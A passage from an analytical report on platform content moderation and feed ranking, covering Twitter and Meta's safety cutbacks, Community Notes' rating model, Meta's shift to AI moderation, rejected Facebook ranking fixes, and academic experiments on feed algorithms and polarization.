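Facebook had failed to review Burmese posts adequately in 2017, and four years later it still had the same problem in other countries. It had made some progress by then, including software that could apply its training in one language to others. But a worldwide prevalence figure is a poor measure of what users in Afghanistan see.

### Twitter's cuts and the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees a week later. The first round spared most of the trust and safety department, but further cuts followed, including thousands of contractors. By the end of May 2023 the company had 30% fewer people working on trust and safety worldwide, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. The number of engineers among them had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55.

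*X under Musk's Leadership* (Hickey et al., 2025) found that the weekly rate of hateful posts was about 50% higher through May 2023 than in the months before Musk bought the platform. The increase began shortly before he took over, and the researchers said they could not attribute it to any particular policy. Besides cutting staff, Musk let many banned users return and changed the rules, so the study does not isolate the effect of the staff cuts.

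Other companies cut jobs in the same period. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs across the company between November 2022 and mid-2023, though it continued to report about 40,000 people working in safety and security. Platforms could also reduce moderation without cutting staff, by relaxing their rules. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had changed the results of past US presidential elections, including 2020.

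### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and drop several restrictions on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta would still use software to detect illegal content and severe violations, including terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but for lesser violations it would usually wait for a user to report a post. It would also raise the confidence threshold for automated removals.

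Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta was "going to catch less bad stuff" but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and thought that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. On those figures, it was wrongly removing at least hundreds of thousands of items a day.

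Mistaken enforcement is a serious problem, and more moderation tends to make it worse. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the Australian commission in July 2026 that the earlier system had restricted some Jewish users who spoke out against antisemitism. But a company can reduce mistakes either by improving its software or by removing less, and its choice affects the people who encounter hateful posts.

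Meta kept much of its work against influence networks, which had begun with the Russian accounts of 2016. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described new removals of networks that targeted India, Poland and Moldova. Meta mainly cut its moderation of hate speech and false stories, where people disagree more about what others should be allowed to say.

### Community Notes

Meta replaced US fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system Twitter had begun testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

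A majority vote would not achieve this, because the largest political group among the volunteers could publish whatever it liked. Twitter's software instead fits a model to all past ratings:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- r is the predicted rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).
- μ is the average rating across the whole system.
- iᵤ is how generous this user is as a rater.
- iₙ is how helpful people find the note after the model allows for their viewpoints.
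- fᵤ and fₙ are positions on a scale that the model infers from who agrees with whom. On political subjects, it usually resembles left and right.

The software publishes a note if iₙ is high enough. Suppose 90 raters are on the left (fᵤ = 1) and 10 are on the right (fᵤ = −1), and set μ and iᵤ to zero. If 80% of the left-wing raters and none of the right-wing ones find a note helpful, it gets 72% of the vote, but its iₙ is only 0.4, halfway between the two groups' rates. A note that 60% of each group finds helpful gets 60% of the vote but has a higher iₙ of 0.6.

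This makes it difficult for one side to capture the system. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that posts on X received about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have without one. But most of a post's spread happens in its first hours, and notes often arrive later. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai et al., 2024) found no evidence that the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts.

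Most notes are never published. Rosen said in September 2025 that more than 70,000 contributors to Meta's version had written 15,000 notes since April, and that 6% had been published. That is about 900 notes in five months across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. False claims that one political side strongly believes are especially likely to go without a note, because people on the two sides are least likely to agree about them.

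Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company has asked the Board what to consider before introducing the system abroad. In a filing for the second half of 2025 under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how the practices reported there applied to its products.

### AI in place of reviewers

Meta then began to automate the jobs themselves. People had done almost all of its integrity reviews of new features, but *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), a report by the US radio network NPR carried by WYSU, described a plan to give most of this work to AI. That October, Meta laid off staff in the division responsible for the risks these reviews covered. According to Thubron's *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation*, the company's chief compliance officer for products told the staff that automation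 had reduced the number of roles it needed.

Contractors also lost work. A Spanish union said 2,059 people in Barcelona were affected when Meta ended its agreement with Telus, a Canadian company that had reviewed content for it since 2018. Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung* reported that Meta denied this reduced its capacity to moderate.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) added that a system would take over only after it had outperformed the existing methods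 in every test. People would still write the rules and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

By June 2026 large language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main motive was to help pay for the company's AI investments, but Meta denied this. Some employees complained that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected these complaints too, and said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

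Meta can therefore replace reviewers without abandoning moderation. Review work can expose people to distressing images, and The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) notes that Meta has relied on thousands of contractors to do it. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. This could narrow the gap that Haugen's documents revealed, but Meta gave no accuracy figures for individual languages in its announcement.

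The best evidence for these gains comes from Meta's own tests. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the same kind of model enforces a rule and checks the results, an insult it fails to recognize could stay up and go uncounted.

### What changed after the cutbacks

The clearest change is that Meta acts on much less hate speech. On Facebook, the number of items it acted on fell 79%, from about 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. On Instagram, it fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. Facebook's third-quarter total was lower than the 1.6 million it had reported for late 2017, before most of the hiring. Good told the commission that he didn't know whether the switch to waiting for user reports explained the whole drop.

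The number of hate speech items Facebook acted on had already fallen by more than four-fifths before Zuckerberg's announcement, from 31.5 million in the second quarter of 2021. The counts alone don't show why. Removals could have declined because people posted less hate speech, the software wrongly flagged fewer posts, the rules permitted more, or the company looked less hard for violations.

Meta emphasizes the reduction in moderation mistakes, which its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put at more than 75% in the United States. But a company that removes 75% fewer posts will make 75% fewer wrong removals even if its judgment has not improved.

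Precision, the percentage of removals that are correct, is a better test of judgment. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta had estimated one or two mistakes in ten before the changes, so this is an improvement, but probably too small to account for most of the 75%. Precision also doesn't count the posts that a company misses.

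Prevalence has stayed about the same in most categories. One exception is violent and graphic content, which on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, then rose to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the fall to adjustments in its detection software and the rise to world events. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement.

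These figures count against the prediction that rule-breaking content would flood the platforms, but they are weaker evidence on hate speech. When Meta permits a kind of insult it used to forbid, views of it no longer count towards prevalence. Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Meta said several increases in late 2025 came largely from changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work.

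Outside groups have reported worse results. In January and February 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts linked to white supremacists, terrorist groups and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, according to Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals*. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report.

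The ADL itself chose the items and judged that they broke the rules, and it cannot show how many Instagram would have removed before 2025. The test still matters because Meta now depends on user reports to find much of the hate speech on its platforms. Meta told Fox Business that its commitment to tackling antisemitism was unchanged, and it denied at the Australian hearing that its new approach had increased antisemitic content. But the commission heard of at least four antisemitic posts that Meta had first cleared, then removed when asked to look again.

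*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that another campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concluded that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) reports that a watchdog found a sharp rise in violent threats against members of Congress. Both findings are consistent with the fall in enforcement, but they come from critics of the company, and political tension could also have increased the number of threats. A firmer answer would require applying the 2024 rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change.

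### Meta reversed ranking changes too

One argument for changing the ranking objective is that moderation lasts only as long as a company is willing to pay for it. Meta's January 2025 announcement supports the point about moderation, since the company chose to cut its rules and enforcement. But Meta also chose to cut ranking fixes that day, so the announcement doesn't show that ranking changes last longer.

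Meta said it was removing most of the demotions it applied to posts its software suspected of breaking the rules, and would require more confidence before using the rest. The end of US fact-checking removed another demotion, since a "false" rating had reduced a post's distribution and a Community Note does not. Meta also stopped reducing political content in the feed, which it had done since 2021. It would again rank political posts from the people and Pages a user followed more like other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

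Other ranking changes have lasted longer. Meta still counts a predicted angry reaction against a post, a change that did not make Facebook users less active. YouTube has spent a decade shifting its ranking from watch time towards viewer satisfaction, and expected satisfied viewers to return. Facebook also changed its ranking through blunter emergency limits in 2020, but withdrew most of them within months.

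These few cases suggest that whether a fix lasts depends more on how much money or engagement the company loses by keeping it than on whether it acts on posts or on the ranking. Moderators have to be paid every year, so they are an obvious target when a company wants to save money. A ranking change doesn't have that yearly expense, but if it reduces use of the app, managers will have a reason to reverse it as long as they judge the feed by engagement.

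## Why platforms chose moderation over ranking changes

Between 2017 and 2020, Facebook employees repeatedly proposed changes to the software that ranked posts and recommended groups, and executives rejected or weakened many of them. Leaked documents and interviews reveal some of the reasons. Far less is public about similar decisions at YouTube and Twitter.

### Proposals that Facebook refused or weakened

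In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. She attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described her presentation and two later attempts to act on such findings.

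Common Ground, a Facebook task force, worked on polarization in 2017 and 2018 with the support of Chris Cox, then the company's chief product officer. The team wanted to reduce the vilification of opponents, not change people's opinions. It suggested recommending a wider range of groups and letting a group's moderators move an argument, such as a fight about vaccines among parents, into a temporary subgroup. In mid-2018 the team warned that such changes might lower engagement. It called some of its proposals "antigrowth" and said they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". Cox lost most of his fights over these changes, and the team later disbanded.

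The other proposal, "Sparing Sharing", came from Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before taking over the News Feed integrity team in January 2017. When a feed ranks by engagement, someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts influences it far more than someone who does so on 15. Facebook's most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. Uribe's team wanted to reduce the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought this would also help against spam and operations like Russia's in 2016.

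Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, and other executives objected, and the dispute went to Zuckerberg. He told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%. According to people briefed on the meeting, he also asked them not to bring him something like that again. Suppose the original plan would have counted a hyperactive user's 1,500 actions as 750. If the effect shrank in proportion to the weighting, the approved version would have counted them as 1,350.

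In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook was already making this change for politics and health, and she proposed extending it to other topics. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she told colleagues afterwards in a memo that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. She wrote that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the engagement metric Facebook adopted in 2018.

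Later that year another team asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that objectionable posts became less visible in early tests, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

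Facebook said the reporting on Common Ground and Sparing Sharing was one-sided. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, wrote that the *Wall Street Journal* had relied on "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignored dozens of changes that Facebook did make. The newspaper later corrected its companion podcast, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), which had wrongly described executives as taking no steps against polarization. The original article did mention some partial successes, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. Employees who lose an argument have more reason to talk to reporters than those who win, so press accounts probably overrepresent proposals that executives rejected.

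### What a fall in engagement would cost

Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers, so the most obvious explanation is money. In 2021 the company expected to spend about $5 billion on safety and security, or about 4.2% of that year's revenue of about $118 billion. If revenue moved in step with engagement, a ranking change that lowered engagement by 4.2% would cost as much each year as the whole safety operation. Even a 0.5% drop would cost about $590 million.

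The comparison's weak point is its assumption that revenue falls in proportion to engagement. Facebook can show more ads per hour, and advertisers may pay more for each ad when there are fewer. When the company switched to MSI, time spent fell by about 5%, yet its researchers concluded that the change had raised revenue. If a 1% fall in engagement cut revenue by only 0.25%, engagement would have to fall by about 17% before the loss matched the safety budget. The comparison explains why a manager might worry about a small fall in engagement, but nobody outside Facebook knows what any of the refused changes would have cost.

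Managers did watch for small drops in engagement. Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, described the routine in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021). Engineers tried each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement too much. Every few days they received alerts when likes or comments were down. Models for catching rule-breaking posts went through the same test, but they had an advantage over new ranking weights, which affect every post in the feed. By Facebook's own estimate, hate speech made up about 0.05% of views in 2021, so removing all of it would barely affect total engagement.

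A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called "Tim", described the financial motive more directly in an interview published in March 2026. He said his team had worked to reduce borderline content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, until Meta began losing ground to TikTok and senior management told staff to allow more of it. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who he believed reported directly to Zuckerberg.

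Meta replied: "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." Tim is one anonymous witness, and the article cites no document that records the instruction. His account is still important because it describes Meta relaxing a ranking fix for a business reason, while most of the other evidence concerns fixes that never fully launched. Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, reports that a former engineering director criticized how Instagram handled children at a trial in Oakland that August, and that Meta had tied pay to keeping them online.

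In July 2020, Zuckerberg told a House subcommittee that Facebook had no incentive to carry harmful content because people don't like it (The Markup, *Facebook Had an Anxiety-Producing 2020*, 2020). His claim had some basis, since advertisers had boycotted YouTube over extremist videos and users can leave a site they find unpleasant. But a few months later, the "bad for the world" test suggested that people may open an app more often because of posts they disapprove of. If so, a company that judges a change by a few weeks of sessions will see sessions fall when it demotes those posts, even if users would be happier without them in the long run.

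### Who had to approve a fix

Safety staff could seldom change the ranking on their own. At Facebook, every significant ranking proposal from the integrity teams needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees called this review "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Rosen said it responded to criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate how people might misuse their products. Both reasons are sensible, but requiring so many approvals gives each participant a chance to block a change.

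Matt Motyl, a researcher who ran ranking experiments at the company from 2019 to 2023, described a similar problem at Instagram Reels, the short-video service that Facebook launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. He told the BBC that safety staff could not introduce a protective feature unless the teams in charge of Reels agreed. Those teams had reasons to refuse, he said, because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". Another former senior employee said the company had assigned 700 people to expand Reels while denying safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work. An internal study that Motyl shared found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in those on the main Instagram feed.

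Even without a veto, dividing the work between ranking engineers and moderators tends to leave moderators to deal with harm. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation software from 2020 to 2024, compared his colleagues to people who design a car's engine and rely on another team for the brakes. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said. Backstrom, the Facebook vice-president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and added, "That's why we have an integrity team." If the engineers who set the ranking objective expect others to handle its side effects, a company can come to rely on moderation without ever comparing it with a different ranking.

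Hao described a related pattern in Facebook's Responsible AI team. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a group to study how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led much of the work that brought machine learning to Facebook's ads and feed. But the group focused on bias, such as an ad system that shows housing offers to white people but not to minorities. Hao argued that Facebook preferred this subject because work on bias could help it avoid regulation without slowing its growth. She wrote that if the team had tried to tackle misinformation, it would have been "set up for failure".

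The team's choice to work on bias is weak evidence by itself for Hao's argument, because bias is a real harm and Facebook had already given misinformation to its integrity teams. The argument depends more on how executives repeatedly weakened or stopped those teams' proposals.

Safety and growth also conflict at companies other than Facebook. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in technology companies and civil society. She concluded that business incentives conflict with user safety and lead companies to chronically underinvest in it. Her participants would benefit from larger safety budgets, and workshops collect opinions rather than measure spending. Still, her conclusion suggests that companies may not have been keen on moderation. They may have underfunded it too, and accepted it mainly because it interfered less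 with growth than ranking changes did.

### Fear of charges of political bias

Facebook also worried about accusations of bias against conservatives. In 2016 critics had accused it of keeping conservative stories out of its list of trending news, and Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush, then became more involved in ranking decisions. The integrity teams had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral measure against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative posts more. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, negative reviews by Kaplan's policy team ended work on a system for classifying extremely polarized content. The "Eat Your Veggies" process also stopped a plan to demote clickbait about politics more than other clickbait.

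Kaplan argued against Sparing Sharing by asking what would happen to Girl Scouts who shared heavily to sell cookies, according to people who heard him. He later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. He also said he had wanted more "discipline, rigor and responsibility" in the process. Uribe said he left Facebook because executives were too focused on how integrity changes would affect American politics. In other countries, he said, proposals like his affected the left more heavily.

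Political concerns also stopped a fix that didn't involve ranking. A tool called "correct the record" would have told people that they had interacted with a false story and directed them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed it because most of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. The policy team also limited a system for demoting "hate bait" (posts that break no rule but attract hateful comments), so Facebook used it in groups but not on Pages. Rosen disputed both accounts. He said the notices had worked less well than Facebook hoped, and that demoting Pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a Page by flooding it with abuse.

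Fear of bias can't by itself explain why Facebook preferred moderation to ranking changes, because "correct the record" was close to a warning label. That fear better explains why the company preferred to act on posts that broke a written rule. A company can cite the rule when it removes a post, but it can't do so when a new ranking weight happens to reduce the readership of one party's supporters more than the other's. In September 2018 managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Facebook would no longer suppress hostile posts about groups that a user disliked unless the posts broke a specific rule.

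### Fixes that a company can count

Moderation also produces figures that a company can give to legislators and reporters. Rosen began his reply to the *Journal* with the 2018 change to News Feed, but he gave no measure of its effect on divisive posts. The figures he gave, such as the size of the safety staff and the proactive rate for hate speech, were about moderation. In a later memo, Facebook said it had removed more than 150 covert influence operations since 2017 and more than 5 billion fake accounts in 2020.

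Platforms could count the posts that moderation removed, but a ranking change has no comparable total. To show that new ranking weights had reduced harm, Facebook would have had to publish how much harm the old weights had caused. Legislators could ask about ranking but had limited legal power to order a company to change it.

Leaked documents show that appearances influenced at least one decision. In a test called "Project Daisy", Instagram hid the number of likes on posts but found that this did not improve teenagers' experience. It still gave everyone the option to hide likes. Executives had written in an internal discussion that the press and parents would see this as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who worked with Facebook on misinformation, told Hao that the company's leaders "always do just enough to be able to put the press release out".

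In organizational sociology, "decoupling" means that an organization adopts public programs to satisfy outsiders but keeps them separate from the decisions that matter to its business. Facebook's safety teams fit that description only in part, because they removed a great deal of harmful material and sometimes won ranking changes. The published totals of moderators don't show why Facebook hired them, since a company that hired moderators purely to protect users would also want to tell Congress how many it had.

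### Doubts about the cause and the alternative

Some executives may not have believed that ranking was to blame for political divisions that were older than Facebook. People who heard Zuckerberg speak in private said he thought social media had little responsibility for polarization. "You can't impose tolerance top-down," he said in October 2019. Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Anyone who held these views would have reason to remove threats of violence but little reason to redesign the feed.

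But Zuckerberg had also said that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. Representative Debbie Dingell asked him at a March 2021 hearing whether that was still true, according to *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (Ohlheiser, 2021). His claim doesn't prove that Facebook divided the country, but it makes it harder to maintain that ranking had nothing to do with the spread of harmful posts. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring company Facebook bought in 2016, told the BBC that executives were "genuinely introspective" at first but then became defensive, insisting that they were not responsible for all polarization when critics had only claimed that Facebook contributed to it.

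Facebook also had no proven replacement for engagement as a ranking objective. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. "There are no easy silver bullets," he said. That experience gave executives good reason to be careful about adopting another objective, especially one based on surveys that few people answer.

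This excuse was weaker by late 2020. Facebook had a model that predicted which posts users would consider bad for the world, and after the November election it gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. That made mainstream news more visible and highly partisan Pages less visible. At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent, and John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, said the company would study them. Neither signal could have replaced engagement immediately. But under the condition Zuckerberg set in April 2020, a reshare fix that passed a test on every other measure could still be rejected because of its effect on MSI.

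### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The "bad for the world" experiment isolates concern about usage as a motive better than the other cases do. The team already had a working model, the judgments came from users, and nobody is known to have raised a political objection. In its summary, the team wrote that it tried something else because sessions fell. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no News Feed change was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent" and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. His statement doesn't rule out usage as the deciding factor, which the summary indicates it was.

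Zuckerberg's reason for weakening Sparing Sharing is much harder to determine. The proposal would have reduced the influence of Facebook's most active users and affected the far right and far left most, and Kaplan questioned whether it was fair. Any of these could have led Zuckerberg to weaken it, and no published document gives its expected effect on engagement.

Zuckerberg's condition for Stepanov's proposal is also ambiguous, because it was based on MSI and not revenue. He had told the public that interacting with friends and family was good for people, so he may have believed that a fall in MSI would hurt users. Facebook used MSI both to judge whether the feed was serving people and to keep its business healthy, so outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell the two motives apart. Tim said managers mentioned the stock price, which would suggest a business motive, but his account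 needs support from documents or other witnesses.

The need for approval is compatible with these explanations, because the other motives took effect through it. A growth team with a veto can block a change to protect revenue, and a policy team can block one to avoid a political fight. A better test would be to check whether safety staff made more ranking changes at companies where they didn't need permission.

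YouTube also depends on advertising, yet it changed its ranking objective, so dependence on advertising does not force a company to keep the same objective. But YouTube expected the change to help its business, so its example doesn't show what a company would do if a new objective were likely to cost it money permanently.

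## Experiments that changed the ranking, 2020 to 2026

Critics who say the platforms fixed the wrong thing assume that a different ranking would have done better. Facebook's leaked experiments are only a partial test of this assumption, because they mostly measured what people saw and how much they used the app. Since 2020, academic researchers have changed the order of posts for tens of thousands of volunteers, then asked them about their political opinions, moods and feelings towards the other party.

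Many of these experiments measured affective polarization, which is hostility towards people who support an opposing party. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across an electorate.

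### Three experiments during the 2020 election

During the 2020 presidential campaign, academics and Meta researchers ran three experiments on American users who had agreed to take part. Meta altered their feeds, and the researchers surveyed the users before and after the election. The academics took no money from Meta, the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

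One experiment removed predicted engagement from the ranking. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom had a feed that showed the newest posts first from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on both platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

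These changes had little visible effect on what people thought. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) reported that people with the chronological feed showed no significant change in affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The chronological feed changed the ranking objective, and it made the supply of information worse in one respect. Platforms demote posts by lowering their ranking scores. A feed sorted by time doesn't use these scores, so switching to one removes the demotions along with the engagement predictions. Critics who want platforms to stop ranking by engagement therefore need to say what should replace it.

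The second experiment tested a proposal similar to one that Facebook's own staff had made. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, and the researchers detected no effect on their beliefs or opinions.

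That result supports the claim by Facebook's staff that reshares spread unreliable material. It also shows that limiting reshares reduces real news. But the treatment was stricter than the limits the staff had proposed, which applied only to posts that had already passed through several people. A narrower limit might have kept more of the news that friends passed on directly.

The third experiment tested the idea that feeds divide people by surrounding them with their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For the treatment group, Facebook demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that its software predicted would share the user's political leaning. It demoted them as strongly as it could without leaving some people's feeds nearly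 empty.

Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Sources from the other side supplied 20.7% in the control group and 27.9% in the treatment group, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. The treatment group also saw less uncivil content (2.81% of views, compared with 3.15%) and less content from repeat sharers of misinformation (0.55%, compared with 0.76%). Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly.

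Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They also tested 272 subgroup effects and found none that were statistically significant.

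### Why the feeds changed and attitudes did not

Civic posts made up a small share of what people saw on Facebook, 6.9% for the median American user. In the like-minded experiment, people in the treatment group saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. If 6.9% of the 51 posts removed were political, the treatment took away three or four political posts a day. Participants also had television, friends and other websites as sources of politics.

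Participants in the treatment group also compensated to some extent, since they were more likely than the control group to engage with a post from their own side when they saw one. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is difficult, perhaps especially during a contentious presidential election, when many people have already made up their minds.

Another possibility is that the experiments came too late. Most adults in the study had used Facebook for years, and three months of a different feed might not reverse any effect the old one had on their views. Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment could not measure the effects of earlier use, although they found no difference between newer and older users. For ethical reasons, they also chose to reduce like-minded material instead of increasing it, and they say an increase might have had a larger effect.

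The experiments are strong evidence that none of these three changes would have calmed American politics within a few months, but much weaker evidence that engagement ranking had done no harm by 2020.

### The emergency measures in the comparison group

The experiments compared each new feed with Facebook's ordinary one, but the ordinary feed changed during the experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced its 63 break-glass changes in the same period. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper on the chronological feed.

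Bagchi's team used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets and sorted the outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers' accuracy. Views of untrustworthy news fell by around 24% as a share of all news views between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The drop matters because some readers took the original experiment to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. That experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one.

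By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. The ordinary feed had 59% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the measures had cut the ordinary feed's amount by 24% throughout the experiment, the figure would have been about 78% without them. The ordinary feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. The real correction is probably smaller, because about six weeks of the experiment came before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the calculation is only a guide.

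Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that comparing against a different ranking system might have changed their results. That general caution is fair and partly answers the objection, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking system had changed partway through the study. Bagchi's team argued that other results, including those on partisan news, might also fail to repeat under Facebook's normal ranking.

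Their own estimate has weaknesses too. False stories may have surged around the election, which would exaggerate the later fall, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect. Still, the fall came while Facebook was giving more weight to publishers' quality scores and demoting posts about voter fraud. This is some of the best public evidence that Facebook could reduce people's exposure to unreliable news by changing the ranking.

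### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching a feed algorithm on and of switching it off. Researchers should learn more from switching it on if people's earlier use of a ranked feed has a lasting effect. The team paid 4,965 active American users of X to stay on either the "For you" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, or the chronological "Following" feed, for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X had no part in the study.

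About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to one of the two feeds and compared those who switched with those who stayed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (SD) | Effect of switching it off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
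| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| View that criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
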